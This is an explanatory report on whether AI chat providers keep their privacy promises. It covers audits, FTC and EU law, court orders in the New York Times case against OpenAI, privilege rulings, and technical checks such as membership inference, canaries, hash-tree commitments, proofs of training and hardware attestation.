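Captain Compliance reports that Delve's packages cost $6,000 to $15,000, far less than large accounting firms charge, which suggests that most buyers were small companies. The case therefore matters more to a hospital buying a letter-writing app from a start-up than to someone choosing between the biggest AI providers. The hospital might receive a SOC 2 report that looks much like OpenAI's. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the report is worthless, the companies that relied on it may be the ones that face legal liability.

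### Examiners on site

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups study its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This is closer to a real inspection. The assessments don't cover what happens to customers' prompts, but their terms suggest what a privacy inspection might look like.

One of the four, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks on site from early December, with access to selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts from training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the staff and can remove non-public information from the published report. Transluce takes no payment. It will publish what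 it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, and will give the unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

An examiner with similar access to training datasets and storage logs could investigate complaints like those of Buckmaster and Thom. The company would still control which records the examiner saw, but a published list of refused requests would be informative, and SOC 2 reports don't include one.

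### How US law treats a broken promise

The United States has no general privacy law that sets rules for chatbots nationwide, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 law that bans deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so a provider that promises not to train on a chat and then trains on it by mistake may have broken the law.

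The closest precedent is the FTC's case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever. The company told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until 2019. Everalbum also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made it delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

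That remedy goes further than deleting a file, because the company also loses what it gained from the training. An AI provider would lose a model trained on a mathematician's drafts, though the mathematician wouldn't regain priority. But a regulator might hesitate to order it. Everalbum was a small company with a specialised product, while a leading chatbot model costs far more to replace and has millions of users who did nothing wrong.

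The Zoom case shows how the law applies to technical claims. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption since at least 2016, but it held keys that could have let it see and hear its customers' meetings. A settlement that became final in 2021 required Zoom to set up a security programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years, but imposed no fine. An AI provider that called its chats "end-to-end encrypted" while its servers held the keys would be making much the same claim.

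The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It first obtains an order and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, so a wronged user can only complain to the FTC or look for a claim under state law or a contract.

The law against deception applies whatever kind of information a promise covers. A false claim about how a provider handles an unpublished proof is as deceptive as one about how it handles a medical record. The law is therefore one of the few public protections that fit semi-confidential data.

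### What European law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives business customers and individuals rights they can use before anyone has proved a breach. It covers only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person.

When a hospital sends patients' letters to a provider's API, the hospital is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the provider is its "processor". The processor must follow the hospital's instructions, report breaches, get permission before bringing in other suppliers, and delete or return the data when the service ends. It must also give the hospital the information needed to show that the processor complies, and allow audits, including inspections.

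A standard agreement often lets the provider answer an audit request with its existing SOC 2 report or ISO certificates. A large bank may be able to negotiate its own inspection, but a small clinic will usually get the same documents as other customers.

For an individual's chats on a consumer service, the provider is normally the controller, so the user can send it requests directly. The user can ask for a copy of their personal data and an explanation of how the provider uses it, and the provider normally has a month to answer. The user can also ask the provider to erase the data, though it can refuse in some cases, for example if a law requires it to keep the text. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

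A mathematician may be able to use these rights too. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data because they reveal how that person thinks. The same reasoning could cover draft proofs in a chat history, as long as the provider can still connect them to an account. Once the provider has de-identified the text, it doesn't have to identify the author again just to answer a request. The right of access then fails for that text, which is the material OpenAI's statement about the fluid-flow proofs left in doubt.

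The rules on trained models are less settled. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It added that regulators could order a company to erase a dataset or, if milder measures wouldn't work, the model itself.

### Recent actions against AI providers

South Korea's regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent, and told DeepSeek to have the prompts destroyed. It also found that users had been unable to keep their prompts out of training, and DeepSeek then added an opt-out. Italy's regulator had blocked the service in January, after the companies behind it replied that European law did not apply to them.

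Italy also fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025 over its legal basis for using people's data, its privacy notice and its lack of age checks. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain, among other things, how they use and share what users tell them.

In the 2025 actions, regulators relied mostly on what they could observe from outside or demand in writing, such as privacy notices, missing settings, network traffic and the companies' own answers. None of the actions was about a provider secretly training on chats after users had opted out. Regulators can also demand internal records, but they need a reason to ask for the right ones.

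### The order to keep deleted chats

Courts can override a provider's promises even if the provider wants to keep them. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, The New York Times wanted to look for people who had used ChatGPT to get around its paywall. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order overrode OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise for millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

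OpenAI's chief operating officer wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) that the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and the ordinary API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers using ZDR.

ZDR customers were exempt because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. OpenAI does store Enterprise chats, and these were exempt only because the judge clarified at a hearing on 27 May that her order excluded them. A hospital on an Enterprise plan was therefore relying on one judge's view of what the case needed. Even under ZDR, a court could order a provider to preserve whatever ZDR's exceptions allow it to store.

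OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved the next month. But the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving new logs from accounts linked to website domains that the news companies had identified, wherever the users were.

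As of October 2025, OpenAI still held data from April to September 2025. Only a small legal and security team could access it, and OpenAI could use it only to meet legal obligations. If someone deleted a ChatGPT conversation in June 2025, OpenAI might still have had a copy months later.

### Twenty million conversations

The same case soon led to OpenAI giving chats to the other side, which is more intrusive than keeping them. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the newspaper first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. The two sides later argued over a sample of 20 million, which OpenAI had drawn from consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The sampled chats therefore predate the preservation order, and OpenAI had kept them in the ordinary way.

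OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the news companies' work. Wang rejected this and ordered the company to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. She refused to reconsider on 2 December 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. According to *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026), the court found the logs relevant and thought the privacy concerns were dealt with by anonymising them and by a protective order limiting who could see them.

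OpenAI complied. It masked names and other private information and set up controls to stop the newspaper from copying or printing material that wasn't directly relevant. The newspaper's lawyers and experts could still have read a half-finished proof in the sample. The practical risk was small because they had no interest in mathematics and weren't free to use the proof. But the mathematician would not have known that anyone had it.

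In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. According to the same article, both Wang and the newspaper pointed out that Anthropic had been willing to hand over five million conversations in a separate case.

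Wang had been more protective of the newspaper's own AI use. When OpenAI asked for logs of it, the newspaper answered that it would first have to check more than 80,000 entries for legally protected material. The court estimated that this would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million, according to Susskind. It found the logs irrelevant to the main issue and the burden disproportionate. The newspaper could argue this because it was a party to the case and had lawyers reviewing its files, whereas nobody checked the 20 million chats on behalf of each person who wrote them.

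### Are chats with an AI legally privileged?

US law shields some material from courts and prosecutors. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit, so that one side can't read the other's strategy. In 2026 judges began to decide whether either covers conversations with a chatbot.

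The first was Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to write reports on possible defences after learning that he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents in a search of his home. Heppner's lawyers argued that he had written them to talk to counsel, had included things counsel had told him, and had later shared them with counsel.

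Rakoff ruled against Heppner on 10 February and explained why a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). He gave three reasons for rejecting attorney-client privilege. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, use them for training and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice from a lawyer, since nobody had told him to use it. Rakoff also found that the documents were not work product, because Heppner had prepared them without his lawyers' direction and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

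The second reason affects other users most. Rakoff relied on the published policy of February 2025 and did not discuss whether Heppner had allowed training on his chats, so a training opt-out might make no difference, because the policy would still allow disclosure. A business contract that bars both training and disclosure would weaken the argument about confidentiality but leave the other two reasons in place. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) concludes that Rakoff's reasoning extends to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. Rakoff did say that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent if counsel had told Heppner to use it.

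Most civil rulings since then have given users more protection. The table draws mainly on Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, which counted at least eight opinions in about four months.

| Case | Who used the AI tool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States v. Heppner | A criminal defendant, without the lawyers' direction | No protection |
| Warner v. Gilbarco | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work product, because AI programs "are tools, not persons" |
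| Morgan v. V2X | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work product, but the plaintiff had to name any tool that received confidential material |
| Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive | A company's representative | Most of the chats were work product, but the company had to list the documents shared with ChatGPT |
| Assini v. Hayward | A defendant without a lawyer | The court cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI for the account's contents |

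The disagreement is narrow. Texas Lawbook separates the question of whether a chat counts as work product at all from the question of whether sharing it with an AI company gives up the protection. Rakoff answered no to the first, so he never had to decide the second for work product. On the second, the courts in Warner and Morgan reasoned that a party loses this protection only by disclosing material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Sharing material with an AI company normally doesn't meet either condition.

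The protective rulings apply most clearly to people who represent themselves, because they are both the party and the advocate. Tate goes further. According to Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), the judge read the withheld ChatGPT conversations privately and rejected the argument that a non-lawyer had necessarily given up protection by sharing information with the chatbot. But the judge was applying Texas's broad rule, and none of these decisions binds courts elsewhere. As of Baker Donelson's count, no appeals court had reviewed any of them.

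Most prompts can't qualify for either protection because they have nothing to do with legal advice or a lawsuit. A court could normally obtain a mathematician's drafts if it found them relevant. If the mathematician later asked a chatbot how to prove priority over a rival, whether that prompt was protected might depend on which court heard the case and whether a lawyer had suggested using the chatbot.

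Zero data retention by the provider also doesn't remove copies on a user's own device, and those copies can end up in court. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reports that in a dozen recent cases with chatbot logs in public court records, many of the logs came from users' devices, as they did in Heppner's case.

### Pressure to keep records

A customer that chooses ZDR to stay out of other people's lawsuits may have to justify that choice if it faces a case itself. On 3 December 2026 the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, issued guidance on how federal prosecutors should judge a company's use of AI. Prosecutors should consider whether the company's records allow a reliable account of what its people and its AI systems did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*). The guidance names ZDR as an example of a choice they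 should test for reasonableness, given the risks of the use and whether the company kept other evidence.

The guidance creates no new legal duty, and a hospital that uses ZDR to protect patients can easily justify it. ZDR is harder to justify for an AI agent that signs contracts overnight if nobody keeps a record of its instructions. A company can avoid most of this problem by keeping its own logs while the provider keeps none. Investigators can then demand the logs from the company, but the company will know about the demand and can contest it.

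### How breaches have come to light

Every penalty described here depends on somebody first finding out that a promise was broken. NBC News reported in 2019 that Everalbum, which sold a face recognition product, was using people's photos to develop the technology. Reporters and security researchers, who could examine Zoom's software, noticed in 2020 that its encryption did not match its advertising. The Delve allegations began with a leaked spreadsheet. In each case, evidence existed outside the company's own machines.

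A provider that wrongly keeps a prompt may leave no visible evidence, and an auditor with a sample of 60 will almost certainly miss a rare error. Unless an employee reports the problem or a hacker publishes the stolen text, the FTC and European regulators have no reason to open a case, and even a customer with a strong contract doesn't know there is anything to sue over.

Some courts now ask users to certify facts about AI tools that they can't check. In Airbnb v. Tillman, a trademark case in Kansas, a protective order required anyone submitting the other side's confidential files to an AI tool to first certify in writing that they could delete the files from it. Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer, gave OpenAI's Codex access to a folder containing Airbnb's files without making that certification. He argued that the files had never left his hard drive, but on 2 December 2026 Magistrate Judge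 Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the program access to the files was the same as submitting them. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay some of Airbnb's legal costs.

Tillman had told Airbnb that he could erase the folder and the results saved on his own machine, but he could not vouch for any copies the provider might store or back up (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Few users could vouch for more than that. A large customer might get the provider to sign a certificate of deletion, which would let the customer sue if it proved false. But the person signing for the provider would rely on the same deletion software and internal logs that the auditor had sampled.

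## Can anyone prove what a model was or was not trained on?

Language models usually predict text from their training data a little better than similar text they weren't trained on. A user can therefore test a finished model for traces of a chat without the provider's records. A provider can create stronger evidence by publishing a fingerprint of its training data in advance and proving that it trained the model on that data. Users' tests need few resources but are seldom conclusive. Providers' methods can settle whether an exact copy of a text was in the data, but researchers have mostly demonstrated them on models far smaller than the leading ones.

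### Testing a model for a text

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on models they could only query, including some trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets came from hospital discharges, so showing that a person's record was in it would by itself reveal that the person had been a patient.

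Most tests on language models start from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. A low loss is only weak evidence that the model was trained on the text, because some texts, such as textbook definitions, are easy to predict even if the model never saw that copy. Stronger tests compare the model with many reference models, some trained with the text and some without, to see which group it resembles.

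This is much harder with large language models. Training even one reference model is very expensive, and a text that appears once among billions barely changes the trained model. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that ordinary writing is full of near-copies, so a text that was never in the training data may still overlap heavily with one that was.

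In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether better tests would solve the problem. They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a fixed pool of up to 100 million examples of web text. They could then test any text in the pool against 128 reference models, about half of which had been trained on it.

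The test's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text from the training set above a random text from outside. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Among models trained for one pass over the amount of data usually recommended for their size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was 0.553. The AUC reached 0.753 for a model with 140 million parameters after one pass over a smaller dataset than recommended. Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 287 were not in it.

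Repetition made training texts much easier to detect. The AUC for a small model was 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 when the researchers used half as much data and went through it twice. For another model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes. Longer texts and those that came late in training also tended to be easier to detect. A chat that a provider used several times in fine-tuning might therefore be easier to detect than one mixed into pretraining data.

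The models in this study were small by 2026 standards, and detection got easier as models grew if the amount of training data stayed fixed, so the exact numbers may not apply to larger models. But a mathematician who wants to test a leading chatbot can't train even one reference model for it, let alone 128, and would have to use a much weaker test.

### Why a positive result isn't proof

Suppose a test does flag the mathematician's draft. To convince a court, the mathematician would have to show how often the test would flag a draft that the provider had not used. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody outside the provider can work out this false-positive rate. Measuring it directly would mean retraining the model many times without the draft, and outsiders don't have the rest of the data, the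 exact training procedure or the money.

A test isn't shown to be reliable just because it flags few texts that the model can't have seen, such as drafts written after its release. Newer drafts differ in topic and notation, and the test may be detecting those differences. Comparing the draft with earlier versions that never left the mathematician's laptop has a similar flaw, because a finished version is usually more polished and may be easier for a model to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it.

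Zhang and colleagues also point out that a model can learn about a work from other people's writing. They imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could have picked "Leo Osborne" instead. A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it had learned the name from encyclopedias, reviews and fan sites. Someone who tested the model by comparing the real book with a "Leo Osborne" version would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the book.

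*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests frequently flag texts that merely resemble something in the training data. This is a serious problem for research drafts, which tend to build on published papers. A test might flag Buckmaster's drafts on fluid flow only because they resemble the papers he started from.

Getting a model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word would be much better evidence, since this is very unlikely to happen by chance. But models rarely reproduce text that appeared only once in their training data. Hayes and colleagues estimated that, of the texts their test had correctly identified as training data for one model, even the easiest to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

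### Planting a canary

A canary is a unique random string that someone plants in data to test later whether a model trained on it. It avoids the problem of the false-positive rate because the person who plants it controls the randomness. A mathematician could do it like this:

1. Write 1,000 strings of the same form, such as "Reference code" followed by 20 random characters.
2. Pick one at random, and deposit the list and the choice with a trusted third party. Otherwise the mathematician could run the test first and then claim to have planted whichever string did best.
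3. Add the chosen string to chats with the provider and use it nowhere else.
4. When a new model comes out, measure how likely it finds each of the 1,000 strings, and rank them.

If the model never trained on the planted string, it has no reason to favour it over the other 999, so the planted string comes first with a probability of 1 in 1,000. More generally, if there are N strings and the planted one has rank r, the p-value is

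p = r/N

If a string is chosen at random from N candidates, a model that had not trained on it has at most an r/N chance of ranking it in the top r, because at most r candidates can hold those places, however the model ranks them. This bound doesn't depend on the model's size, its other training data or how the provider trained it.

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) reports an early demonstration in which researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small model's training data. After training, the model assigned that sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with any other nine-digit number.

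Several canaries can give a clear result even if no single one does. Each needs its own list and its own random choice. If m canaries have p-values p₁ to pₘ, let P be their product and let L = −ln P. The combined p-value is then at most

P × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lᵐ⁻¹/(m−1)!)

Suppose three canaries rank 20th, 45th and 80th out of 1,000. The best of these is only a 1 in 50 result. The three p-values multiply to 0.000072 and L is about 9.54, so the combined p-value is about 0.004, or 1 in 250. The mathematician has to count every canary, including those that ranked poorly, and allow for the number of models tested.

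Repeating one canary has a different purpose, to make the model more likely to learn it. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) used existing strings as canaries. These were hashes, long random-looking codes, from a programmers' question-and-answer site. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, had trained on text from the site, and the researchers could reliably detect the hashes that occurred at least 90 times in its training data. A researcher who put the same canary in every chat for several months might reach that number, but someone who pasted in one draft would not.

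### How a canary can fail

The biggest obstacle is that consumer chatbots return text without the likelihoods needed for the ranking. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses a secret key to hide a pattern in how words appear together, then looks for that pattern in the suspect model's output. However, one person's chats may be too small a share of the training data to affect how a model writes.

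Filtering can also remove the canary, because providers try to strip passwords and personal details from chats before training, and a random code looks like a password. Wei and colleagues assume that their strings survive such processing. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) instead uses ordinary sentences, which contain nothing odd for a filter to remove. The owner of a set of documents rewords each one several times, releases one version and keeps the others private. If a model consistently assigns higher likelihoods to the released versions than to the private ones, it was probably trained on them. This test again requires access to the model's likelihoods.

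Deduplication, which removes repeated passages from training data, could reduce 90 copies of a canary to one. A model trained on only a few copies may still rank the canary no higher than expected by chance.

A negative result therefore doesn't prove that a provider didn't train on the chats. Even if all the chats reached the training data, the provider may have turned them into practice problems first, which would keep the idea but remove the canary.

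A positive result is strong evidence that the string reached the training data, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything useful from the draft beside it. The test would be most useful for checking whether a training opt-out works. A consumer group could plant the same canary in several hundred accounts with training switched off. If a later model ranked that canary first among a million similar strings, that would strongly suggest that data from those accounts had been used for training despite the opt-out.

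### Committing to the data in advance

A provider that has done nothing wrong can't use the model to prove it. It can prepare evidence before a dispute by publishing a commitment, a short code that binds the provider to a specific set of training data without revealing the data.

The code comes from a hash function, which turns any file into a number of fixed length. Changing a single comma gives a different number, and finding two files with the same number is practically impossible. To cover a whole dataset, software hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one number remains. This structure is called a hash tree or Merkle tree, and the last number is its root. The provider publishes the root before training begins, and can't alter a document afterwards without changing the root.

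To show that a document was included, the provider reveals the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. Anyone can then recompute the path from the document to the published root. As *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, the proof needs about log₂ n hashes for a dataset of n documents. For a billion documents, that is 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

To show that a document was not included, the provider also has to sort the documents' hashes in numerical order before building the tree. It can then reveal two adjacent hashes, one below the draft's hash and one above, which leaves no place where the draft's hash could be. Someone also has to check that the whole list is sorted, because otherwise the provider could have put the draft's hash somewhere else.

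Both proofs cover only exact copies. If the provider corrected one spelling mistake before training on the draft, it could truthfully prove that the original was not in the tree. Recording where each item came from would help. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each hash covers the text, its source, its licence and a record of how software processed it. The trainer can then prove that its training batches stayed within a quota for each category. If a provider set the quota for user chats to zero, outsiders could check a statement like Anthropic's that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, though they would still have to trust the provider's labels.

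### Checking that training followed the list

A provider could commit to a harmless dataset and then train on another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the task of ruling this out "proof-of-training-data". In its scheme, the provider gives a verifier its data, code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The verifier runs three kinds of check.

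- The starting weights and the order of the data must follow from a hash of the dataset. Changing one document would change the whole order, so the provider can't easily invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
- Each checkpoint should predict the most recent batch of data unusually well. The researchers found that models overfit briefly to what they have just trained on, and faked checkpoints don't show this pattern.
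- The verifier repeats selected stretches of the training and compares the resulting weights with the provider's.

The new tests added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting the repeated stretches. The researchers tried them on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion. They warned that the scheme would miss a modest amount of extra data hidden in a few stretches of training. One mathematician's chats could therefore go undetected. The scheme also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance, and the verifier has to see all of the provider's data and weights.

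*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update to a model in a signed chain. Each record contains fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after the update, and software checks a random sample of updates by replaying them. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower. When undeclared data was present in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to sabotage a model, replaying 1% of the updates caught it almost every time.

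Smaller amounts of undeclared text could still go undetected. If the text affects only one update, a 1% sample of updates has a 99% chance of missing it. It would have to affect about 300 updates for a 95% chance of detection. The fast version also relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't tamper with that program. Outsiders need at least the model's weights to check the result, so the method doesn't cover models offered only through an API.

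### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the statement is that running a stated procedure on a committed dataset D produced a committed model M, or M = Train(D). *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to models built from decision trees, defines such a proof by two requirements. Nobody should be able to produce a valid proof without having such a dataset and model, and the proof should reveal nothing about either beyond the commitments.

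Such proofs can be quick to check because a verifier doesn't have to repeat the computation. Most of the work in training is multiplying large grids of numbers. To check that A × B = C, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes far less work than the full multiplication. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate checks of this kind that keep the numbers hidden.

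Producing the proof is the slow part, because it has to cover every step of training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with about 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a run of 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take about six months.

Fine-tuning steps have now been proved on larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters in *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The method changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model. Each step used a single training example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus several minutes to prepare the commitments. Checking a proof took less than four seconds. For the slowest model, proving 10,000 such steps on one processor would take about 29 days, not counting the commitments.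 *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that software can fold the proofs of separate steps into one certificate for a whole run. But a certificate for the adapter does not show what the original model learned in pretraining.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving a finished model's loss on a text instead. The provider commits to the model, an auditor then picks the text, and the provider proves the loss without revealing the weights. They estimate that a proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, based on separate measurements of the main operations. The proof doesn't show what the provider trained on, but it could solve the canary test's biggest problem, because the provider could prove the loss for each of the 1,000 strings. At 131 seconds each, that would take about a day and a half on one processor.

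| Method | What it can show | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The declared data produced the model, apart from small additions | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the training cost, plus repeated stretches |
| Liu and Sharma | The recorded updates used the declared data, with a chance of missing rare exceptions | 2.02 billion | Training up to 19% slower |
| Kaizen | Every training step followed the stated procedure on the committed data | 10 million | 882 seconds per step |
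| Liao and colleagues | The same, for an adapter only | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per one-example step, plus commitments |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's loss on text chosen by an auditor | 13 billion | About 131 seconds per text, plus a one-time commitment |

The leading models are much larger than any of these and train for far longer. Some researchers are more optimistic about closing the gap. Liu and Sharma cite a June 2026 paper by Pierre Peigné and two colleagues titled "Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible".

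### What a perfect proof would miss

Even a valid proof that training on dataset D produced model M doesn't show how the provider made D. If D contained a practice problem made from a mathematician's chat, the provider could truthfully prove that the chat was not in D, although the idea was. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a provider commits to its data and weights, proves that the weights came from training on that data, and later answers auditors' queries about them. An auditor could search for text similar to the chat as well as exact copies, but a well-disguised practice problem might share almost no words with it.

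A proof of training can also miss data used in an earlier, undeclared training run. A provider could train one model on users' chats, use it to write thousands of worked solutions, and then train a second model on those. A proof for the second model would be valid but would not reveal that the chats were used. To rule this out, the provider would have to declare every model that helped produce the data and prove how it trained each one. The same applies if training starts from an existing model's weights instead of random ones.

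Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the model, so it could protect ideas as well as wording. Researchers have built a zero-knowledge proof that a trainer limited the effect of each example and added the promised noise, as differential privacy requires. According to Liang and colleagues, the proof took about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 parameters. The limit would also have to apply to everything derived from a person's chats, so the provider would still need to track where its data came from.

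### Which of these could have helped Buckmaster or Thom?

Neither mathematician could have used the users' tests to find out whether OpenAI had trained on their drafts. Neither is known to have planted canaries, and an ordinary membership test could not have distinguished training on their drafts from training on published papers on the same subjects. OpenAI also produced both results with internal models, which outsiders could not query. Even if the mathematicians had planted canaries months earlier, they would have needed OpenAI to run the test or to prove the losses in the way Liang and colleagues propose.

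A dated commitment would have been much more useful. If OpenAI had deposited the root of a hash tree with an outside party before it trained each model, it could have shown Buckmaster and Thom whether exact copies of their sessions were in the data. Hashing takes very little compute compared with training, so compute is not a good reason to avoid it. If the tree had also included a record of each item's source, and OpenAI had kept the links to those sources when it removed users' names, an independent examiner could also have looked for summaries and practice problems made from the sessions.

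That would probably have been enough to replace "cannot rule out" with a yes or no for any material that OpenAI had labelled correctly. A full zero-knowledge proof would have added assurance that OpenAI had trained on the committed data, but the published systems are too slow for models of that size. If the answer had been yes, neither method would have shown whether the sessions affected the result. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without them and see whether it still found the proof.

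## How can a user's device check what a server is running?

Tests and proofs about training come too late to keep a prompt secret, because the provider already has the text. With remote attestation, the server's hardware signs a statement identifying the software the server is running, and the user's device can check that statement before sending anything. This requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates running code and data from the machine's owner and operator.

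### What the hardware adds

A TEE is meant to stop the operator from copying text out of the server's memory, which the operator can do on an ordinary machine. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so someone who taps the memory modules gets scrambled data. The processor also blocks the operating system from reading that memory. The operator can still stop the program or unplug the machine.

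The protected program is often a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Intel's technology for protecting virtual machines is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

An operator could run an ordinary server and claim that it had a TEE. To let users detect this, the manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for it. Anyone can use the certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip, as long as nobody has extracted the key.

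### One letter, step by step

Suppose a doctor's phone is about to send a patient's discharge letter to a service of this kind.

1. The server measures its software. As it starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before running it. If the operator has added a line of code that copies every letter to a log, the hash comes out different. This rules out a secret change to the software.
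2. The protected software creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key in the TEE. This prevents the operator from decrypting the letter elsewhere.
3. The chip signs a statement that contains both the hash and the fresh public key. An attacker who intercepts the statement can't replace the key with their own, because that would invalidate the signature.
4. The phone checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. This rules out an ordinary computer posing as a protected one. In many systems the phone also supplies a random number for the chip to sign, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
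5. The phone looks for the hash in a transparency log, a public, append-only list of software releases. This rules out a genuine chip running software that the provider has kept secret.
6. The phone encrypts the letter with the fresh public key and sends it. The provider's front-end servers, and any contractor that runs them, can pass the letter on but can't read it.

If a check fails, the phone doesn't send the letter. An ordinary encrypted connection gives much weaker evidence, because the phone can confirm that it has reached the right company but not what that company's servers will do.

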